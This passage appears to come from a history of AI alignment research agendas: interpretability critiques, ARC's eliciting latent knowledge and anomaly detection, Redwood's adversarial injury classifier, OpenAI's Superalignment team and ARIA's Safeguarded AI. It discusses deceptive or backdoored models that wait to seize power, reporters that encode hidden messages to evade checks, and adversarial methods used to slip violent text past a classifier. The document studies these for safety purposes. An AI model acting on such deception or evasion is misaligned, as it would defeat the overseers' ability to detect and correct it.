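Even a perfect set of features would be too large for researchers to read. Olah's main hope was that features come in families, such as one neuron for each combination of a word and a language, so that people could understand them in groups. He accepted that other AI systems might have to do some of the reading, but he was uneasy about relying on AI to check the safety of AI, because the checker might not be trustworthy either.

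### The critics ask for practical results

By 2023, critics were asking what this work had made possible. Stephen Casper's series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, judged interpretability by its usefulness as an engineering tool. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) summarised and extended his critique. According to Segerie's summary, Casper argued that practitioners hardly used interpretability tools, and that nobody was publicly known to have used one in production on a leading model such as ChatGPT. Casper also complained that researchers chose favourable examples, worked on toy problems and depended too much on human labour. He thought interpretability should be tested against other methods on the same tasks.

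Segerie went further and claimed that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He pointed to researchers who had recently found ways to make leading language models misbehave without studying the models' internals. He suspected that people in AI safety would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing.

He objected to Olah's goal on the grounds that danger does not lie in single features. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking draw on many ordinary features, and a model could deceive people without any one part of it being dangerous. If so, an auditor could not tell whether the model was safe even from a complete list of its features.

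He also doubted that auditors could find deception this way. In one of the studies Casper had singled out as impressive, researchers took a network that generated pictures of churches, marked the trees in the pictures and found the units most responsible for them. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared. But the researchers could see the trees, whereas a deceptive model's answers look like an honest model's, so nobody knows what to mark. Segerie also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when the auditors look. It may only begin to plan once it has an opportunity to seize power, much as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

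The results so far did not suggest that complete understanding was close. One well-known study had found the circuit that GPT-2 small, a small language model, uses to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". According to Segerie, the study covered a single word of output and did not explain why those two names were the candidates. Researchers studying a model with only two layers had revised their explanation of one mechanism four times, and it still accounted for only 86 per cent of the model's performance on their measure.

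### What the defenders said

In a reply to Segerie, Richard Ngo objected to the demand for a practical purpose. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. His argument is close to Lakatos's advice to be patient with young research programmes. But as Segerie answered, the same argument could defend almost any research. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie had counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 at the end of one training course.

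Hubinger replied that Segerie had quoted his view that detecting deception with interpretability was hard, but not his view that the alternatives were even harder. Segerie preferred chain-of-thought monitoring, but Hubinger thought training a model not to write down deceptive thoughts might only teach it to hide them better.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended the ambitious goal but was pessimistic about reaching it. He argued in his comments that mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Success would mean that researchers could divide a model into parts and explain almost any part picked at random. Each explanation should account for 90 per cent of what training had put into that part. Roughly, someone who understood a whole model that well could build one as good as the original would have been with 90 per cent of its training compute.

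Greenblatt estimated that explaining a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing work fell far short of this. Researchers who studied curve detectors, neurons in a vision network that respond to curved lines, had explained about half of the loss. Greenblatt thought this was probably well under 10 per cent on his measure, because early gains in training take much less compute than later ones. He also complained that researchers carefully selected the parts they explained and still did badly. His standard gave the agenda a result that researchers could clearly fail to reach, which Olah's essay had not done.

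Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind instead saw interpretability as a way to create new tools for other safety methods to use, and did not think anyone could predict those tools in advance. He wanted researchers to apply their methods to practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, even if other methods currently did them better. He argued that this "keeps you honest", because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he partly sympathised, because the work that does best on a practical task may not be the work that solves superposition. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in favour of practical tasks.

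More than a year after publishing his critique, Segerie reassessed its claims. Sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected, and he now thought his claim that auditing for deception was out of reach was a little too strong. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

He also doubted that the autoencoders could support enumerative safety. He wrote that they reconstructed only about 65 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, and that a model rebuilt from that much would be very poor. They were not faithful by Goh's 2019 definition. Segerie also described a model that behaves well until a secret trigger appears in its input. He expected that an autoencoder trained only on text without the trigger would show no feature for deception, however well it scored.

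## 2021 to 2024: from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

Interpretability researchers hoped to find out what a model knows by studying its parts. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, set out its goal of training the model to report what it knows. Within a year, its researchers had set aside most of the training methods they had proposed and were looking for a mathematical theory of explanation. ARC still wanted solutions that work in the worst case, although the change is often described as giving those up and settling for heuristics.

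### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves to explain the problem. The owner can watch the diamond's room through a camera but can't operate the building's many sensors and devices, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the current video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show if the system carried them out. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then picks the actions whose predicted video gets the highest rating from that model.

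Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still appear to show the diamond in place. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on the owner staying ahead of the AI system.

The predictor already has the missing information, because it can predict what the camera will show after the tampering only if it takes the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report facts, such as the tampering, that it uses but does not show in its output.

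Developers could add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They could train it only on plans simple enough for people to know the correct answers, and hope that it would also answer honestly about plans that nobody understands.

Training might produce either of two reporters. The first, the direct translator, converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the room. The second, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

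Both reporters answer correctly about every simple plan, because people can see what happened and their beliefs are true, so the training data cannot distinguish the two. Labeling mistakes would make things worse, because the human simulator would copy them and score higher than the other reporter. The two give different answers only about plans that fool people, which are the plans where the owner needs an honest answer.

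### Builder and breaker

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes an AI system for which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker only has to show that developers could build such a system, not that they are likely to. If the builder can't find a flaw in the counterexample, the strategy fails and the builder has to propose another strategy.

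The breaker's question must also be about something plain, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the predictor must be relying on the true answer in its own calculations. These rules kept out arguments about borderline cases and what "knowing" means.

Christiano and colleagues first looked for ways to collect better training data. A person could operate the building, try to fool other people and then label the result truthfully. The breaker replied with a reporter that imitates the most careful human observer possible. It would catch every trick that a person could think of, but miss those that depend on physics no person understands. The builder then gave the people AI assistants to help them learn the physics. But training a network to make predictions may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than doing science, and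 ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly more computation than training the AI system without it. The assistants might therefore never catch up with what the system knows.

The next approach was to penalise the human simulator for something other than its answers. The table lists five such penalties, why each might work, and the breaker's reply.

| Penalise a reporter if it | Why this might favour honesty | Counterexample |
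|---|---|---|
| is complicated | Translating a few concepts looks simpler than imitating a whole human mind | If the predictor is large enough, translation is the more complicated task |
| computes a lot | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating people may be cheap on every case in the training data |
| relies on the predictor's final results | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the video | It may be clear that people will notice nothing before it is clear whether a theft will occur |
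| works with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A human simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
| tells inconsistent stories about similar cases | The human simulator considers each case separately | It can learn to keep its stories consistent |

None of the penalties worked in the worst case, though Christiano and colleagues thought that some of them made dishonesty harder.

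They gave two reasons for such a strict standard. A method that works on AI systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The standard also let them reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to program and test one. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), placed ELK within a plan for solving the whole alignment problem in the worst case.

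The agenda could end with the builder finding a strategy that nobody could break, which would then be ready for experiments, or with the breaker finding one case that defeated every strategy and made people doubt that ELK was possible at all. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress towards one of these by the end of 2022. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture at 25 per cent, whereas Olah gave no date or probability for his "north star" for interpretability.

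### The prize contest

In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC offered the public between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposing a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had listed. The deadline was 15 February. An entrant could therefore win without solving ELK, as long as ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat the proposal.

By mid-January ARC had judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he sat on ARC's board. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest eventually drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

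Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalizing sudden changes of answer. Suppose a robber hides a theft by putting up a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. On each attempt the screen goes up twice as fast as the time before, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The robber's actions and the direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts, then abruptly switches to reporting that the diamond is safe.

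ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence would hardly change the predictor's state, but would completely change what that state represents. The honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty would fall on the wrong reporter.

The most common approach among prizewinners was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's activations. Honest answers should contain a lot of useful information, but the reporter could also pass information to the second system in a code, through its word choice or its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers. ARC pointed out that a reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts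 that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

The number and quality of the contest entries surprised ARC, and some contained ideas or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered. By the end of the contest, ARC had not accepted any strategy as a solution, and no single counterexample had defeated all the proposed strategies.

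The 197 failures are weaker evidence against ELK than they might seem. Many of the counterexamples assumed that imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. No one knew whether that would be true of real AI systems, and it didn't matter under the worst-case rules. The contest therefore showed that ARC's standard was hard to meet, but not how often the losing strategies would fail in practice.

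### From honest answers to reasons

The 2021 report had briefly mentioned another way to tell the reporters apart, by examining why their answers were consistent. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano called this the group's top candidate from the report and wrote that ARC had shifted to it "almost entirely" over the previous year.

The change of method, which ARC announced openly, also changed what ARC had to discover first. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had recommended ELK partly because researchers could start work without settling what it means to understand a model. They expected the approach based on reasons to run into old philosophical problems. A year later ARC was spending about a third of its research time on one of them, the question of what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour.

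Christiano did not return to the 2021 forecast in this post. Whether ARC had made the significant progress it hoped for depends on how much a promising reformulation counts, because ARC had reached neither of the two outcomes that would have settled the question.

### An estimate that arguments can change

ARC needed a kind of argument weaker than proof. Nobody expects to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network, because a proof has to rule out every exception. Running the network on samples is easy, but it does not explain the results and may miss rare failures.

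*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a kind of reasoning mathematicians already use. If they know how likely two events are but not how the events are related, they provisionally treat them as independent and multiply the probabilities. They revise the result if someone points out a connection.

The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The probability that a number near *x* is prime is about 1/ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, the probability that both are true is about 1/(ln *x*)². Adding this up for every *x* below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

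But the two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if *x* is prime then *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has a smaller, opposite effect. A random number has a two-thirds chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if *x* is a prime above 3, the chance for *x* + 2 is only a half. This multiplies the estimate by ½ ÷ ⅔, or ¾. With similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes, the estimate rises by about 32 per cent overall, to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

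No one has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, and a new argument could still overturn the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu showed how wrong such an estimate can be, using pairs of primes that differ by 1. The same first step gives thousands of these pairs below a million. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Without that fact, the method would have assigned a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many. These probabilities allow for bad luck but not for a connection that everyone has overlooked, which is a serious limitation if people want to use them to decide whether an AI system is safe.

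The researchers proposed logical circuits as a simpler setting for studying the method, since a circuit, like a neural network, calculates its output through a fixed series of steps. In one small circuit, two gates each output 1 with an estimated probability of 3/8. They feed a third gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If the two gates were independent, this would happen with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent. But the gates share an input and usually give the same output, so the circuit outputs 1 on only two of its eight possible input combinations, or 25 per cent of the time.

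Anyone can check all the inputs of a circuit this small. The method would be more useful for very rare outputs. Researchers would need about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², but they might be able to distinguish the two quickly with an argument about the circuit's structure.

### What a theory of such arguments has to do

ARC wanted a program, which it called a heuristic estimator, that could apply this reasoning without human judgement. The program would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best estimate of that quantity. Unlike a proof checker, it would always give an answer, and a further argument could change that answer.

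Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant should be that constant.
- The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates.
- The program should accept ordinary proofs, so that it never gives a negative estimate for something that it has seen proved positive.
- Irrelevant arguments should make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments should make no difference either.
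- If the arguments give no reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt tracked correlations between a circuit's parts and often estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1.

ARC wanted an estimator that could recognise a good heuristic argument straight away, which MIRI's logical induction could not do. Logical induction would eventually learn to give weight to heuristic arguments that kept making good predictions, but it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument above.

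Valid arguments could mislead even a perfect estimator. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either 1 or −1. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse. This can happen by chance, but someone could also choose such arguments deliberately to mislead the estimator.

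### Did the diamond appear for the usual reason?

Christiano's post described how ARC would use explanations once it had them. Developers would collect cases where they were confident the diamond was safe, and find an explanation in the predictor's weights for why the diamond kept appearing in the video. On a new input, they would check whether that explanation still held. He called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

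The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because the camera picks up light from the same unchanged arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaced it with a fake between two frames, the video would look the same only because the robber had copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation would no longer hold. To detect the swap, the developers would not have to ask the predictor what had happened or understand how the trick worked.

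In practice a diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and developers may not know which are bad. Christiano suggested an algorithm for this problem. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90 per cent of the training cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.99 per cent because a lock stops the thief, and in 0.01 per cent because somebody tampers with the camera. The developers don't know that the third reason is the bad one, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.1 per cent of cases.

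The algorithm considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9 per cent of the training cases. Such a set must include the first two reasons but can leave out the tampering. If a lock stops a thief on a new input, every set explains the video, and the algorithm raises no alarm. If somebody tampers with the camera, the set without tampering does not explain the video, so the algorithm treats the case as suspicious.

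Real explanations do not divide so neatly, and even this simple version has a problem if the AI system invents a new way to stop thieves. The diamond will then be safe for a reason that never occurred in the training data, so the algorithm will flag the case just as it would flag tampering. Christiano hoped to solve this by combining sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both readings still depend on the diamond being in place when a new defence works, but not when a robber fools both sensors. He had mostly put this idea aside until the theory of explanation was further along.

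For other uses, an alarm might be enough. Suppose a model gives honest answers during training only because it expects developers to shut it down otherwise, and plans to deceive them later. Its deceptive answers would come from a different internal process, which the same method might detect. Developers could then stop the model and retrain it, if shutting it down was safe.

### Surprise accounting

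A theory of explanation also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposed judging an explanation by how surprising the model's behaviour remains given that explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with a probability of one half carries one bit.

ARC's example was a small logical circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were as unpredictable as a coin toss, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise. Explaining how the circuit's gates fit together can make the result unsurprising, but the explanation adds bits of its own, because each fact it mentions could have been otherwise. Noting that a gate is an OR gate and not an AND gate, for example, adds one bit. The total is the bits in the explanation plus the surprise that remains. Listing all 256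 outputs would explain nothing by this measure, since the list would add as many bits as it removed. The best explanation ARC gave brought the total down to 23 bits.

The one-bit figure assumes that each gate was equally likely to be OR or AND, a choice that ARC's researchers admitted was somewhat arbitrary. They had no general rule for assigning such bit counts in a neural network.

In the same post, ARC described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, in which people prove that a program will behave as specified. ARC's explanations would be mathematical objects and would not have to be in natural language, so explanations too long to read would be less of a problem than they were for Olah. But people would have to trust a theory of what makes an explanation good, and ARC did not yet have such a theory.

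### Did ARC give up the worst case?

ARC's 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, said that a theory of heuristic explanations, and efficient ways to find them, would help researchers distinguish the different processes that can produce the same output. That in turn would help with ELK and with keeping a model aligned on unfamiliar inputs. ARC also hoped to use explanations to estimate the probability of very rare, catastrophic outputs. ARC said it no longer pursued most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

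Despite the word "heuristic", ARC still wanted methods that would work in the worst case. In November 2022 Christiano wrote that ARC was trying to solve anomaly detection in the worst case. In the overview, ARC said that this approach could work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a model had an explanation, a requirement it called the no-coincidence principle. Arb Research's entry on the agenda, *Heuristic explanations*, also lists its target case as "Worst Case".

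The confusion arises because "worst case" describes the range of AI systems a method has to handle, while "heuristic" describes how certain its conclusions are. ARC had never demanded certainty. Even in the 2021 game, the builder won if nobody could think of a counterexample, and a later argument could overturn that judgement.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example of the no-coincidence principle. Some circuits rearrange their possible inputs without losing any information. With three input bits, there are eight possible inputs and 40,320 ways to arrange them. If a random circuit of this kind behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1 in 40,320, and the chance is vastly smaller for larger circuits. If somebody finds a large circuit that leaves every input unchanged, ARC expects its structure to contain a reason.

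The principle matters for safety because a method based on explanations cannot deal with behaviour that has none. Suppose a network did something catastrophic on one kind of input, and nothing in its structure explained why. An estimator that relied on explanations would assign this outcome the tiny probability of a coincidence and rate the network as safe. In the old game, a breaker's counterexample was an AI system that defeated one training strategy, but a counterexample to the no-coincidence principle could threaten the whole approach, so the new goal could fail too.

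ARC already knew of some awkward cases. For example, a network may learn how much more a queen is worth than a pawn in chess because that number fits the results of many games, and there may be no further reason for it. ARC listed such regularities among those a good theory of explanation would have to deal with.

### What the change gained and what it postponed

ARC replaced its search for a way to train an honest reporter with a search for a theory that such a reporter might be based on. Mathematicians could work on parts of the new problem without knowing anything about AI, because a proposed estimator either has all six properties or does not. A theory of explanation would also be useful beyond ELK, such as for detecting deceptive models.

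Christiano thought that existing models already presented hard cases of anomaly detection, though not yet of ELK. He suggested testing detectors on models with backdoors, like the secret trigger in Segerie's example. Johnston and colleagues (2025) later tried many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

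ARC's own experiments were also only partly encouraging. According to its overview, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models better than simple sampling did, but no better than methods that search for the inputs that cause those outputs. ARC could, however, describe theoretical cases in which such a search would fail.

ARC now had to define what counts as an explanation, work out how to use one to detect anomalies, and find explanations in real networks before it could return to its original question about the reporter. Christiano wrote that there was a good chance that the third step would prove impossible under any plan. He was still optimistic, partly because he suspected that every other approach to ELK would also fail in the cases where this one did.

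An anomaly detector also does less than the ELK reporter proposed in 2021, which was supposed to answer any plain question about the world. The detector only flags that something unusual has happened. Unless ARC solves the problem of new defences, the diamond's owner will get the same warning about a theft as about a clever new way to prevent one.

Researchers also lost some of the quick feedback that had made the original game attractive. A breaker could usually see whether a training strategy failed in an imagined case, but judging a method for finding explanations is much harder when no one has settled what an explanation is. David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, later published objections to the plan. By 2026, anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC worked on a more precise conjecture, the matching sampling principle.

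## 2021 to 2026: three programmes that set a measurable target or a deadline

Three other programmes set goals that gave outsiders more to check than Olah's "north star" or ARC's game on paper. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, set out to build a text filter with no failures that anyone could find. OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work on AI systems that would have a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

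### A filter that should never miss an injury

Redwood Research began its project in August 2021, after a suggestion from Christiano. Its researchers wanted a system that did its ordinary job well and, as far as they could tell, never did one specific forbidden thing. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), success would have been the first case of a deep learning system avoiding, with extremely high reliability, a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. The researchers also expected to need new techniques that might help with far more powerful systems.

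*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to any character. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Any injurious sentence that the classifier let through counted as a failure.

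The researchers set the threshold at about 0.2 per cent, as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. At that level the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered one about half the time, so the strict threshold hardly reduced quality.

To make the classifier more reliable, they used adversarial training. People look for inputs on which a model fails, label them correctly and train the model again with those inputs included. Redwood did this in three rounds:

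- Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the contractors' examples to produce many more.
- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The three rounds added about 19,000 labelled examples. Each time, the researchers removed as many ordinary examples as they added, so that a later classifier could not do better just by having more data. They then timed how long contractors took to find a failure. The table gives the averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

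| Minutes to find one failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

### What the extra minutes measured

Finding a failure took about twice as long after the training, which was an improvement but fell far short of eliminating failures. At these rates, a contractor using the tool would find about 37 failures in an eight-hour day before the training and 18 after it.

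Ziegler and colleagues used time as a proxy for the failure rate, which was too low to measure well. They also had people label 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each of the four classifiers they compared, including the one with no adversarial training, missed two or three of those. Two misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 340. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the researchers would have needed about 300,000 snippets containing injuries with no misses, which means labelling about 12 million snippets at the same frequency of injuries.

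The researchers themselves described a weakness in the proxy. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so contractors mostly wrote borderline cases. In one, a character's remark implies that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Training on such examples did not remove the worst failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a violent sentence that the classifier would let through. In it, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 per cent.

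Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs that a text had been written to fool it. If so, contractors would need longer to succeed with the same tricks, but the classifier would be no safer on anything else. The number of misses on the ordinary test set did not fall, which fits this suspicion but is weak evidence for it, because the classifier started with two misses and had almost no room to improve.

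### Redwood corrects its own account

Redwood published its first blog post about the results in May 2022. In September its researchers wrote that they "fell well short of that target", that the first post's tone had been too positive, and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They also added a notice to the top of the May post. Their correction was as plain as MIRI's statement that its main project had largely failed.

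The academic paper gives a more favourable account, although it hides nothing. In its summary, Ziegler and colleagues present the doubled attack time as a main result. They later state that some failures remained and that preventing every failure may be impossible with current techniques, so they propose proxies instead. Someone who read only the summary could still conclude that the aim had been to make attacks slower. The September post puts the original target beside the result, a comparison that auditors of clinical trials had to make themselves.

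Redwood clearly admitted that it had failed, but its result was a less clear reason to change course. Its researchers thought they had made too many avoidable mistakes to show that the goal was unachievable. They had used small models, which failed even to learn the adversarial examples they were trained on, and had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. MIRI's failure left similar doubt about whether its goal was achievable, but Redwood published its design, numbers and mistakes, so other researchers can judge for themselves.

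Redwood's researchers also came to doubt the target itself. The classifier could let an injury through because it did not understand the sentence. A larger model would understand more and score better, but this would teach researchers little about alignment, where the worry is a system competent enough to do harm, for example by breaking into its own data centre and feeding the operators false information. They now wanted test tasks that only a capable model could fail. Meeting the 2021 target might therefore have done less for the end goal than they had hoped.

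Redwood's researchers kept adversarial training as their method but moved to simpler tasks, where an attack would still either succeed or fail and a program could check the result automatically. Redwood later turned to AI control, which plans for models that may be working against their developers. The September correction fully passes four of the five tests. It passes the second only in part, because the experiment was inconclusive about the old goal.

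### Four years and an automated researcher

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It wanted to solve the problem of controlling them within four years, by July 2027.

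The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* describes the team's aim as solving the "core technical challenges". It is much harder to say what would count as solving them than to check whether OpenAI met its date. Redwood, by contrast, specified a precise result but set no date.

OpenAI's team planned to first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. If this worked, people would have to align only one system of roughly their own ability. That system could help align a stronger one, which could help align the next.

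The plan thus replaces a problem that may be too hard for people with one they may be able to solve. But it brings back what MIRI called the tiling problem, in which an agent has to trust a successor that it cannot check action by action. OpenAI's researchers would not need a formal proof, because they could test each generation before relying on it. Small risks would still add up over successive handovers. If there were ten, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all ten went well would be about 60 per cent.

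Progress towards an automated researcher is also easier to measure than progress in alignment. A developer can count the research tasks its systems complete, and the number will rise as the systems become more capable. But the count does not show whether their conclusions about safety are right. A flawed argument that the next model is safe can look as complete as a sound one, and a misaligned system might have a reason to write a flawed one.

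OpenAI's partial answer was a plan for the team to deliberately train misaligned models at the end of the process and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. The testers would know the right answer because they had introduced the fault. But they could introduce only faults they knew how to produce, and a superintelligent system might have others.

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he leads alignment research. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he says that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve, which gives some support to the step-by-step part of the plan. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, by then chief scientist at Redwood, had found that basic methods of using AI to help people supervise stronger AI worked better than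 he expected, but he thought a lot would stop working once models were far beyond human ability. Both were describing a problem that remained unsolved for the systems the Superalignment team was meant to prepare for.

### What happened to the promised computing power?

To support the work, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. The most natural reading is that OpenAI would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to alignment over the four years. That amount would be fixed, so if OpenAI's total supply grew tenfold, it would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

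OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. That month, Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, attributes the departures of Leike and several others to the shortage. These accounts come from anonymous insiders, but outsiders had no better evidence because, unlike the deadline, OpenAI's allocation of compute was not publicly visible.

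The wording of the promise leaves OpenAI a possible defence. OpenAI promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it described the new team as its main bet while expecting many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have spent the promised amount on alignment without giving it to Sutskever and Leike's group. Fortune's sources spoke about what the group received, so their account does not rule this out. To check this, an outsider would need to know which projects the company counted as alignment research and how much compute each had used.

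For the same reason, closing the team did not by itself change the goal. OpenAI had also warned from the start that its research priorities would "evolve substantially". That warning covers a change of method, but probably not a change to the promised deadline or compute. The first and last of the five tests depend on what OpenAI has told readers about those two promises since 2024, so closing the team does not settle either test. People reportedly left because the team lacked the resources for its plan. If so, the plan was not tested, and their departures do not show whether the goal was within reach.

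OpenAI later announced a $7.5 million grant for independent research to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that no single organisation could make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial for everyone, and that companies like itself were in a unique position to do the work that needs advanced models and a lot of compute. A company can believe this and still intend to meet a 2027 deadline, so the grant does not show that OpenAI had dropped the goal.

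### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's programme started from a criticism of how developers decide that a model is safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) pointed out that developers test a model on a limited set of questions, or ask skilled people to make it misbehave, and release it if the results are good enough. These tests can show that a model has a problem, but finding none gives little assurance about how it would respond to questions nobody asked.

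David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a guarantee of the following form, where *I* is the set of all conditions the system might plausibly meet:

*P(harm | C) ≤ p, for every condition C in I*

A guarantee that holds "for every" condition is much stronger than a good average. Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid perfectly on ordinary days but causes a blackout whenever there is an extreme frost, which happens on one day in a hundred. It would pass a test that allowed an average failure rate of 1 per cent, but it would not get the guarantee, because it always fails in extreme frost.

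The "gatekeeper" would allow such a system to be used only if it had a verified proof of safety. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a system counts as safe if there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that it harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Other AI models would train the system and search for a proof that it met the definition. A simple program would then check the proof.

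This avoids one difficulty with an automated alignment researcher. People would not have to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. They would still have to trust the mathematical model. If the model left out extreme frosts, the power could fail even with a valid proof. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

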